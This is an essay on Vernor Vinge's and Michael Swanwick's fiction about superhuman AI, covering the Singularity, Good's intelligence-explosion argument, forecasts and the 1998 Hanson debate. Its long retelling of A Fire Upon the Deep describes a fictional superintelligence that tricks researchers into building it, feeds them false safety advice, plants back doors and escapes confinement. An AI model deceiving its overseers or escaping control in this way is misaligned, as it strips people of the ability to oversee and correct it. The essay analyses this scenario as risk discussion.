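# Science fiction about superhuman AI and its influence on thinking about AI catastrophe

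## The books, their authors and the terms they use

Science fiction about superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) depicts people who live alongside minds much better than their own. Between 1981 and 1992, the American novelists Vernor Vinge and Michael Swanwick explored in unusual detail how such minds might come about, whether anyone could hold one captive, and what would be left for humans to do. Some of the first people to write about the risks of AI had read Vinge and adopted part of his vocabulary. The fiction may also affect AI systems themselves, because companies now train them on enormous amounts of text that very probably includes these stories and the arguments about them.

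### The two authors

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. Magazines began printing his stories in 1965, and one of the earliest, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a brain wired directly to a computer's data. His novels and novellas won five Hugo Awards, listed in *In Memoriam* by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), the professional body for American writers in the field. Critics admired his work but did not find it comforting, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor* repeatedly mentions the coldness behind the adventure.

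Vinge also argued for his ideas in nonfiction, which helps greatly in interpreting his novels. He published a short piece on the subject in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and presented a fuller version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. The 1993 paper remains the best guide to what he believed, as opposed to what he wrote to serve a plot.

Michael Swanwick (born 1950) began publishing in 1980 and made his name with short stories, five of which later won Hugos. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Swanwick, Michael*, one of the main concerns of his work is identity, including what becomes of a person when anyone can buy a personality on a chip and plug it in, or when computers run partial copies of people and send them out on errands. His characters tend eventually to head for transcendence, the passage of a person or civilisation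 into a superhuman form.

The only link between the two bodies of work is in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge considers the hopeful idea of an Internet that wakes up together with all of humanity, concedes that this could be seen as a nightmare, and cites Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* as a depiction of that nightmare.

### The books

Three prizes come up repeatedly. Members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugos, SFWA gives the Nebulas, and the Libertarian Futurist Society gives the *Prometheus Awards* to fiction about liberty. A prize is evidence of a book's standing with a fairly small public (there were 1,071 valid final ballots for the Hugos in 2000), not of whether its ideas are true.

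- *True Names* (Vinge, 1981). Hackers who meet in a shared virtual world face one of their own kind who wants power over the real one. This novella entered the Prometheus Hall of Fame in 2007.
- *Marooned in Realtime* (Vinge, 1986). Travellers who have skipped millions of years in suspended time return to an Earth empty of other people, and have a murder to solve. It won the Prometheus Award in 1987.
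- *Vacuum Flowers* (Swanwick, 1987). A woman on the run with a stolen personality travels from the asteroids down to an Earth whose population has become the Comprise, a single networked mind. It received a Locus Award nomination but no major prize.
- *Stations of the Tide* (Swanwick, 1991). A government agent hunts a man who has taken forbidden technology to a planet whose continents are about to flood. It won the Nebula for best novel.
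- *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992). Researchers wake the Blight, a hostile superintelligence that has slept for five billion years, and two expeditions race towards the one thing that might stop it. It won the 1993 Hugo for best novel, in what the Hugo Awards' *1993 Hugo Awards* page records as a tie with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*.
- *A Deepness in the Sky* (Vinge, 1999). Some 30,000 years earlier, two human expeditions fight near a planet of spider-like aliens, and one of them turns its captives into compulsive mental slaves. It won the 2000 Hugo for best novel.
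- *The Children of the Sky* (Vinge, 2011). Ten years after the events of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, its survivors try to industrialise a backward planet before what is left of the Blight's fleet arrives. It was a finalist for the Prometheus Award and won no major prize.

SFWA's page for *Stations of the Tide* dates Swanwick's Nebula to 1991, while other lists give 1992. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the dates differ because the Nebulas were originally dated by the year the winning work appeared, and the ceremony was held the following spring.

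The last three novels on the list share a setting in which physical law limits how intelligent anything can be, and the limit rises with distance from the centre of the galaxy. Vinge called the regions Zones of Thought. No intelligence can exist in the Unthinking Depths, at the core. The Slow Zone surrounds the core and contains Earth. AI stays limited there, and nothing can travel faster than light. Superhuman AI and faster-than-light travel both become possible in the Beyond. The Transcend is the outermost zone and is home to godlike superintelligences, which Vinge called Powers.

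### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This roughly follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* A chess program therefore doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom leaves open how anyone would build such a mind, so the term can also cover the stories' superhuman minds, several of which contain people. Vinge described four ways such a mind might arise: a computer might "wake up"; a large network might do so together with its users; people might become so closely joined to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.

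Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong form. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed could think for the equivalent of a thousand years and still might not arrive at a single human insight.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In the paper that introduced it, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the argument has three steps:

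1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines can design better ones again, and the process repeats until human intelligence is left far behind.

Once one grants the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine would out-design people. It is much less obvious that the process would run away. Imagine a scale of design ability on which the first machine scores 100, its successor 110, the next 115, the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good supposed, and yet none of them ever gets past 120. An explosion requires gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and whether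 they would depends on how quickly the design problems get harder, a matter on which the three steps are silent. (A series that levels off could still level off a long way above human beings. Superintelligence does not need an explosion, though an explosion would bring it on faster.)

Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vinge also expected runaway growth in machine intelligence but didn't share Good's hope. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Much of the later dispute about AI risk concerns Good's condition that the machine be docile.

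Singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which superhuman minds make the future impossible for humans to predict. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a place where the equations stop giving usable answers. Vinge similarly described his as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge noted the precedent but thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind, while he himself considered superhuman minds essential to the idea.

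The term "intelligence explosion" concerns how fast machines improve, and "Singularity" concerns what people can foresee, although the two are often used as synonyms. Machines could reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion, and still bring about a world that nobody had been able to predict. Neither term means catastrophe, although SFWA's memorial notice describes Vinge's idea as a point of no return, after which people cannot reverse the decisions of the intelligences they have made. Vinge did believe that people would lose control in this way, but that claim needs a separate argument.

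Confinement means keeping a powerful AI cut off from the world so that people can study it or use it safely. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers and users intend. A perfectly aligned system would not need confining. The word "alignment" came into general use in AI only after these novels, and Vinge's idea of confinement was broader than the one given here. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could use superhuman machines safely if they constrained them with rules or physical barriers. Vinge treated both as forms of confinement. His example of the rules was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which Asimov's fictional engineers build into every robot's mind. A present-day reader would class those laws as alignment.

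A group mind is one mind made of several linked bodies or brains. The Comprise includes nearly everyone on Earth, while among the Tines, the dog-like aliens of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a handful of animals form one person of roughly human intelligence, and a single animal on its own is barely a person. A group mind therefore need not be a superintelligence, and its intelligence does not determine what happens to its members.

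### What the stories claim, and what AI can do now

Five positions recur in the fiction. The first is that people cannot predict what superhuman minds will do, just as the travellers in *Marooned in Realtime* cannot establish where everybody else went. The second is that nobody can safely confine such a mind, as the researchers who wake the Blight discover. The third is that a superhuman mind may absorb humanity, as the Comprise has done. The fourth is that it may leave people alive but helpless through dependence, meaning they can no longer think, work or govern without the machines that do it for them. In *Stations of the Tide*, computer-run copies of people already do much of their living for them. The fifth is that it may do people good. Vinge warned that the outcome could be "pretty bad", but he also imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods".

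Someone could hold several of these views at once, but the claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest. If nobody can foresee anything about a superhuman mind, nobody can foresee that it will escape, swallow people or be kind to them. Vinge must have believed a weaker form of the claim, since he went on writing novels with Powers in them.

As of December 2026, the world has moved part of the way towards these stories. The strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, the activity that matters for Good's argument. No system yet surpasses the best people in nearly every kind of thinking, so none is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

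The early forecasters, Good and Vinge, both gave dates. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

Three further disputes are about the fiction itself. People disagree about whether it shaped the study of AI risk or only supplied names for conclusions that researchers would have reached anyway. (Good remarked in 1965 that his point was seldom made outside science fiction.) People also disagree about whether a story can be evidence for anything, since its author decides the outcome. The newest dispute is over whether writing about AI changes how AI systems behave. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that AI systems behave badly partly because their training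 text describes AI behaving badly. Researchers can test this hypothesis by training similar systems on different text and comparing their behavior.

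## Vinge's argument that no one can predict a world with superhuman minds

### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge ran into the problem of prediction in 1962, in his last year of high school, while plotting a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. As he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he told his younger sister the whole plot, and she found it dull except for the chimpanzee the scientists would try the link on first. So he wrote about the chimpanzee, and decided that the "important story", the one with a human hero, could wait until this one had made him famous.

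"Bookworm, Run!" shows why the animal was easier. Norman, a chimpanzee, has access to all of the US government's files, but they mostly get in his way. When he searches for a password, he gets a secret report on the mathematics of passwords. He steals a light aircraft and stalls it straight after take-off, even with its manual running through his head. A reader can follow this because Norman knows far more than a person but doesn't think better than one.

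A human hero with the same equipment would soon think better than any reader or the author. Vinge later tried to write such a story, but John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought "Bookworm, Run!" for the magazine *Analog*, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) quotes Vinge as saying that he had extrapolated from technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought that writers face the same problem whenever they imagine the creation of a mind greater than their own.

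Authors can still fake a quick mind. They can spend a month on a retort that a character produces in a second, and they can plant the clues that a fictional detective brilliantly notices. Faking a better kind of mind is much harder, because the author would need to have the better thoughts. Campbell's verdict therefore applies mainly to what Vinge later called strong superhumanity.

Vinge usually got round the difficulty by handicapping the superhuman mind or keeping it out of sight. *True Names* grew out of a joke he made in the late 1970s. He was using his university's computer from home when a stranger opened a chat with him. Each tried to work out who the other was, until Vinge signed off by claiming to be a "personality simulator", a program that imitates a person. Janet Abbate recounts in *True Risks?*, an essay on early fiction about cyberspace, that Vinge realised afterwards he had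 just lived a science-fiction story.

In the novella, a newcomer called the Mailman draws hackers into what looks like a plan to take over the world. It never talks to anyone live, and its replies to messages come after long delays, which the hackers put down to caution. The Mailman is actually a runaway program from a military project, designed to live inside larger systems and grow. It can't yet get enough computing power to think at human speed, so a live conversation would give it away. Two hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, defeat it with the help of government computers and only then learn what it was. Vinge cited the story in his 1993 paper for the idea that someone might run a human-level mind on feeble hardware by accepting that it would be "literally slow", a possibility he called far-fetched.

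The Mailman hardly tests the claim about prediction, then, because it isn't cleverer than its opponents. The superhuman minds belong to the heroes, who merge with the world's computing systems for the length of the battle. Vinge conveys this mostly by describing how small the old self feels. Mr. Slippery is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The heroes then lose this power, and the story can continue among ordinary people. Erythrina leaves a copy of herself in the network, but the novella ends before anyone finds out what the copy becomes.

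*Marooned in Realtime* leaves out the superhuman minds. Its characters were in stasis, inside bubbles where no time passes, when everybody else vanished. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction correctly describes humanity's Singularity in the novel as implied, since Vinge never confirms it. The survivors disagree about what happened. One blames alien invaders, another thinks humanity killed itself off, and a preacher says Christ returned. The last man to enter stasis, who therefore saw the most of what led up to the disappearance, believes people and their machines had been changing so fast that they became something greater.

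The survivors can't settle the question because their main evidence is an empty planet, which they would expect under every one of these theories. If a survivor starts out thinking extinction is three times as likely as transcendence, the odds stay at three to one, because either would have emptied the Earth. Only a fact that is more likely under one theory than the other can change the odds, and the last man's account of the final years is one of the few such facts they have.

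Vinge kept to this method for a long time. The Zones of Thought, where physical law keeps the Powers at a distance, served the same purpose. The magazine Reason observed that the characters in his earlier fiction had escaped the Singularity in one way or another, and that he confronted it directly only in *Rainbows End* (2006), a novel set about twenty years ahead. Even in that novel, humanity has not quite reached the Singularity.

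### The argument of 1993

By 1993 Vinge had turned a writer's difficulty into a claim about history. The claim assumes that someone will make a superhuman mind, which could be a machine, a network, a person joined to a computer or an improved brain. The first three depended largely on progress in computer hardware, which had been improving at a remarkably steady rate. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building pure AI, since in people the hardest problems are already solved. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments as one modest way to begin. He also thought that no one could stop the process, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans an advance only makes sure that somebody else gets it first.

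Vinge argued that prediction would fail after that partly because of speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which works through trials in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that a mind able to run such trials much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

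Speed alone doesn't make events unpredictable, though. If superhuman minds only did sooner what people would have done anyway, a forecaster could make the same predictions with earlier dates.

Vinge's better argument is about what kind of minds these would be. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. People predict one another using many assumptions that would be false of such minds, for instance that each body has one mind and will have the same one tomorrow. Vinge also applied the point to ethics. He thought the new era would not fit human ideas of good and evil, because these assume isolated, unchanging minds that can communicate only a little at a time.

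This identifies which human models would break, and why. It also undermines the strongest version of his own claim, since someone who can list the features of a superhuman mind and work out what follows from them can evidently predict something. Yet Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", which writers of hard science fiction (the kind that tries to respect known science) were the first to notice. They had once put godlike minds millions of years away. Now, he thought, they had to account for such minds even in a story about an interplanetary empire. He went further in the mid-1990s, telling Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, an interview in *Wired* magazine, that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable".

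Vinge was quite willing to predict what would happen before superhuman minds arrived. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs. Radical ideas would become commonplace much sooner than they used to. He put the delay at about eighteen months, down from decades, but admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. The decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters.

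### The forecast dates

Vinge also predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge gave specific years so that nobody could accuse him of letting the date slide. He based the range mainly on hardware. At a 1992 workshop that he cites, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range. But estimates varied widely. Some participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that they might be ten billion times short. Vinge was less specific in the *Wired* interview, where he said that superhuman intelligence would arrive within fifty years if his ideas were true.

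The economist Robin Hanson got a much later date by looking at economic growth since 10,000 BC instead of at computers. His paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) put a switch to very fast growth about a century and a half away.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In 1998 he half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best software anyone can make improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would improve by only a fixed amount in each two-year period.

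Vinge said he would bet on the Counterpoint if people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, and on the Singularity if they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches". In the second case, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he called one future without a Singularity "Legacy Software Forever", and said one sign of it would be software that grows more bloated while bringing less benefit.

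Vinge was good at forecasting developments that would come before superhuman minds, the point past which he thought prediction was impossible. For example, the biological symptom he described has appeared. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose design borrows loosely from the brain, and engineers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

As of December 2026, four years of his window remain. That month, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Vinge based his dates on hardware, so he may turn out to be roughly right about the timing for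 a partly wrong reason. The reason is only partly wrong because Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to arrive some time after the hardware.

Forecasters disagree about whether four years will be enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. But in a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI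 better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If Patel is right, Vinge's window just about holds. If Erdil's median is closer to the truth, the window ends about a decade too early, though its last year was 37 years away when Vinge named it. His forecast would still be more accurate than Good's. Comparing Vinge's forecast with Patel's and Erdil's is rough, since full automation and superhuman intelligence aren't quite the same event. Neither outcome would tell us whether Vinge was right that no one can predict what comes after superhuman intelligence, which is a separate question from when it arrives.

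### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vinge's inference runs from "smarter than us" to "unpredictable", and chess is a good place to test it. A club player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. This is close to a matter of logic, because anyone who could foresee every move the grandmaster would choose could play those moves and would be just as strong. But the club player can predict very confidently who will win. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

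1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. So as the gap in skill widens, the moves get harder to foresee and the result gets easier.

Vinge's claim therefore holds for the grandmaster's moves but not for the result of the game. However, the club player knows that the grandmaster wants checkmate and that the rules limit what both of them can do. People can't count on knowing as much about a superhuman mind, which may want almost anything and may find ways to act that they don't know exist. If they knew its aims, they could predict that it would probably achieve them, even without knowing how. Otherwise, they could predict only that it would get whatever it wanted, which is alarming but not very informative.

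Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding out what such a mind would be trying to do, which is a separate problem from how intelligent it is. An employee can know what a much smarter employer wants. Whether people could know the goals of a mind they had built depends on how they built it.

### Hanson's challenge in 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he tried to pin the idea down. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he reports that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Drexler. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The argument then continued publicly for two weeks that September on the Extropians email list, where enthusiasts for radical technology met.

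Hanson's own commentary criticized Vinge's analogy that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson rejected the idea that any creature is baffling to those far enough below it in intelligence. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't form abstract ideas at all. People can, and they also have language and several sciences of the mind, so he saw little reason why someone couldn't explain even a far more capable mind to them in general terms. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as usual, rather than becoming impossible to predict past some point, as Vinge believed. He was also annoyed that the word "unknowable" had, he thought, stopped a lot of clever people from thinking past that point. Vinge's fans even rebuked people who tried, and Hanson asked Vinge to discourage this by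 rebuking those fans.

Hanson also objected to the speed that Vinge expected. Quicker thinking makes some kinds of work cheaper, but a one-off saving gives a one-off jump in output. Suppose an economy of size 100 grows at 3% a year, and faster minds lift it to 120. If it still grows at 3%, it reaches about 124 the next year. To argue for runaway growth, one has to show that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

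Bostrom, another of the thirteen, saw a practical danger in Vinge's claim, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it a good one. He thought that a superintelligence would reshape the world to suit its values, and that its makers would choose those values, so a forecaster could start from what the makers were likely to want. This supplies the aims that were missing from the chess comparison, but only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, as Bostrom acknowledged. Doing so is the problem of alignment.

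The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that would probably bind any mind, such as the ban on signalling faster than light. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals look unattainable. These limits are solid enough, but they give little help in predicting what a superhuman mind would do.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply to Hanson's argument about goldfish. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In one version of it, the conscious part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person, and all the extra power would lie in what we would call intuition, much as a great deal of human thinking is already unconscious. He ended up claiming only that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some years more, and that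 it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to that.

Hal Finney, whose posts open the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), made the best case for a middle position. He argued that a much simpler mind can get right the few things it needs to know about a greater one. People often say that humans will be to posthumans as insects are to humans, and conclude that humans will understand nothing. Finney pointed out that a butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its instinct amounts to a successful prediction. Lice and cockroaches benefit from humans even more.

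Finney didn't pursue a darker implication of the example. The butterfly has instincts about dangers like those its ancestors met, but none about insecticide. If humans were in the same position, they might predict a superhuman mind quite well in familiar matters but fail to foresee the new danger that killed them.

In the email list's debate over speed, Hanson pointed out that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up greatly over the last century without doing much for growth. Finney answered that there might not be enough computing power yet. He suggested that once computers had more of it than all human brains combined, problem-solving ability might rise with it. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that it would give a doubling perhaps every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough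 to count as Vinge's scenario. That is growth of about 41% a year, which would look like an explosion to most people.

When asked for odds, Vinge rated a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely rapid transition to superintelligence, as the most likely outcome. Just below that, he ranked the possibility that there would be no Singularity because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. This was a bit unfair to Vinge's argument about minds that merge and divide, which Hanson had not refuted, but it fairly described how much Vinge was by then prepared to defend. Vinge did not want people to stop thinking about what lay beyond the Singularity. He enjoyed the speculation himself, and considered it "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough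 for people to respond.

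## Vinge's argument that a superhuman mind cannot be safely confined

Vinge thought people could not protect themselves from a superhuman mind by locking it up until they understood what it would do. He dramatised this failure in *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1992, and a year later he gave his reasons in two short paragraphs of his essay on the Singularity. In the novel, people build a hostile mind by following instructions they don't understand, while the essay describes a mind that escapes because it thinks so much faster than the people confining it.

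### The four Zones

In Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, thought, machinery and travel all improve with distance from the centre of the galaxy, which lets him put superhuman minds and ordinary people in the same plot.

In the Unthinking Depths, around the core, almost nothing can think. Pham Nuwen, the trader who becomes the novel's hero, found this out by accident. He joined a fleet of twenty ships that flew inwards for a thousand years, looking for advanced civilisations, and got about 250 light-years. The ships fell silent one after another as their computers failed or their crews made baffling mistakes. Pham thinks that by the end he had an IQ of about 60, and that he probably killed himself and his crewmates by tinkering with the life support. (Another civilisation revived him thousands of years later.)

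In the Slow Zone, brains work normally but nothing can travel faster than light, so Pham's people spent decades frozen on each voyage. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place entirely in this zone, and its characters don't know that the limit is specific to it. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that they see the limit as simply how the universe works.

In the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and machines can be as intelligent as people. A starship crosses space in tiny jumps, and its computers have to calculate each one first. In the middle of the Beyond, a ship can make ten jumps a second, each a thousandth of a light-year long, and so cover 36 light-years an hour. Further down, computers get worse and the same calculation takes longer, so ships slow to about one light-year a day at the very bottom. Much of the plot is a chase towards the bottom, during which the more advanced side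 loses many of its advantages.

The Powers live in the Transcend. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also places superhuman AI in the Beyond, but the novel's characters assume that nobody can build a truly superhuman mind below the Transcend. A Power rarely stays in contact with lesser beings for more than ten years. Then it loses interest, changes into something else or dies, and nobody below the Transcend knows which of these happened.

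One character compares everything under the Transcend to a deep ocean. The beings at the surface can fish in it and sometimes poison its upper levels, but they can't effectively reach the creatures at the bottom. This gives the human characters a place to live and a role in the story. Vinge told an interviewer from Norwescon, a science-fiction convention, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He admitted in Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that hadn't gone through a Singularity, which he considered one of the main problems in writing modern space opera.

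In his introduction to the novel, the critic Clute (2020) traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region that had been making everyone stupid. Anderson's solar system escapes once, by luck, whereas Vinge divides the galaxy into permanent Zones. The Zones also explain why no superintelligence has already taken over the whole galaxy. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a long and irreverent online essay, argues that without them a single expanding mind would eventually own everything.

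So the galaxy already has a form of confinement that mostly works. High intelligence is physically impossible in certain places, and a prisoner cannot remove that limit by persuading anyone.

### The High Lab

Straumli Realm, a human civilisation near the top of the Beyond, discovers an archive just inside the Transcend that has been off every network for perhaps five billion years. In the prologue to Vinge (1992), a small company of "archaeologist programmers" go there with their families and set up schools. They call their settlement the High Lab. They plan to stay one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make their people rich, and then sell the location.

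The researchers joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb, but they take precautions. They bring their own computers, which they know are clean. They recognize that linking to outside networks would be risky because some Power might seize what they have found. They also reason that a library isn't alive and, unlike a machine, can't act.

To read further into the archive, however, the researchers have to follow its recipes, first for data structures, then for a network, then for additions to the network. They find the new network faster than anything at home, "but surely safe". After about a year, their own computers are only front ends to machines built from the recipes. The researchers have built the dangerous machine themselves, piece by piece, outside the archive they thought they were guarding, though nothing has broken out of it.

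By then no supply ship has called for six months. The archive had suggested this early on, supposedly as a safety precaution, but really as a ruse. The hostile mind, which the rest of the galaxy will call the Blight, is only three days old, so the trap had been working for months before there was any mind to detect. A researcher who checked every morning for a mind in the archive would have correctly found none on almost every day.

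The researchers were overconfident, but they were not simply careless. They took precautions against thieves and a living enemy, yet they carried out instructions they couldn't understand and even took safety advice from the source of the danger. Vinge returned to this kind of false reassurance in the 1993 essay, imagining the startled creators of a superhuman mind protesting that all their previous models were "catatonic".

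Once awake, the Blight can feed the researchers lies through every camera and every message from home. Two of them, Sjana and Arne Olsndot, still grow suspicious. They meet in an airless tunnel and talk with their helmets touching, but the Blight is probably listening through the dust at their feet. The researchers freeze their children for travel, load them onto a freighter, and describe this in their records as preparation for departure. The Blight knows about the escape plan but lets it go ahead because the humans are still of some use and amuse it.

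Less than an hour before it is ready to spread between the stars, the Blight searches the humans' oldest local network and finds an inventory entry showing that someone loaded a data container onto their armed frigate a hundred hours earlier. The frigate and a freighter have just taken off with almost half of the humans aboard. The frigate's crew have shut down most of its sensors to keep the Blight out, but the ship can't jump without the one that reports faults in its drive. The Blight shines a laser on that sensor and gets in through a back door it planted earlier. It cripples the controls, and the frigate destroys itself trying to jump. The freighter gets away, but the Blight scarcely notices because it thinks whatever threatened it was on the frigate.

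The prologue therefore doesn't show that a superhuman mind always outwits people. The Blight had watched this plan and found it funny, but the plan still saved the one thing that could kill it. The humans had help from programs that copied Sjana and Arne, which had come to life inside the network and also plotted against the Blight. The Blight later finds blind spots in its own mind that something other than the humans had put there. Even so, both sides suffer because they underestimate each other.

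Vinge recalls in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that in the earliest draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. He abandoned that version because the plot was weak. In a working note on the new prologue, he worried that he now seemed to be condemning people for wanting to get rich, whereas in the war version they had at least done something wrong. In the published version, sensible people cause the disaster out of an ordinary hope of profit.

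### How the Blight spreads

The Blight conquers largely by communicating. *An Expert Review* quotes at length one of the novel's many public messages, which warns that the Blight has used intelligent data packets to disable the defences of a civilisation called Arbitration Arts and now controls it. According to the message, anyone who has received packets from there should discard them unread. Anyone who has already processed them is probably the Blight by now, and others must physically destroy that site and everything on its local network, even if this means destroying solar systems. Survivors should accept messages only through less advanced civilisations, which can translate them into simpler languages and back. This safeguard resembles the Zones on a small scale, because it protects people by making the channel too crude to carry a mind.

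The Blight also takes over the authorities that populations already obey, so it doesn't have to fight everyone. Clute describes whole peoples reduced to puppets. The Skroderiders, a species of plant-like traders, ride mechanical carts that give them mobility and short-term memory. According to SuperSummary's study guide *A Fire Upon the Deep*, an earlier form of the Blight designed the carts as a hidden means of control.

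Nobody outside the High Lab understands any of this in time. The experts on the galaxy's network mistakenly conclude that the Straumli researchers have created a "Class Two perversion", a malevolent kind of Power that appears about once a century and lasts about ten years. The historical record makes this a reasonable inference, and it is still the consensus after thirty days. A Power called Old One realises the mistake only as the Blight is killing it.

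An intelligence organisation in the story produces a better analysis, titled *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, about a year after the Blight's birth, when it has murdered at least three Powers. The Blight's stability worries the analysts more than its strength. Other Powers change and lose interest, but the Blight shows no sign of doing either, so it might hold the upper Beyond permanently. The analysts also guess that the record was misleading because the Blight had probably appeared before and done such severe damage that recorded history begins with it.

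That guess is the novel's most useful idea about forecasting. If small disasters leave archives intact but the largest kind destroys them, historians will find no records of the largest kind, however often it has happened. The lack of records is therefore very weak evidence about the risk. The same reasoning applies to any catastrophe that would have left no one to report it.

Suspicion also harms innocent people in the story. Fanatics decide that humans are carrying the Blight and destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Pham distrusts a Skroderider named Blueshell and orders him off the command deck of their ship. Blueshell is loyal, and he burns to death rescuing two children. When an enemy can control people without being detected, people have reason to suspect every ally. Earlier alarm would have saved lives, but only if it had been directed at the real threat.

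### The Countermeasure and its price

The freighter lands at the bottom of the Beyond, on the medieval world of the dog-like Tines. The freighter carries the Countermeasure, a machine that came from the same archive and looks like mould growing in the ship's walls. The machine isn't conscious and can't act effectively without guidance. Pham, who has fragments of the dead Old One in his head, merges with it and directs it.

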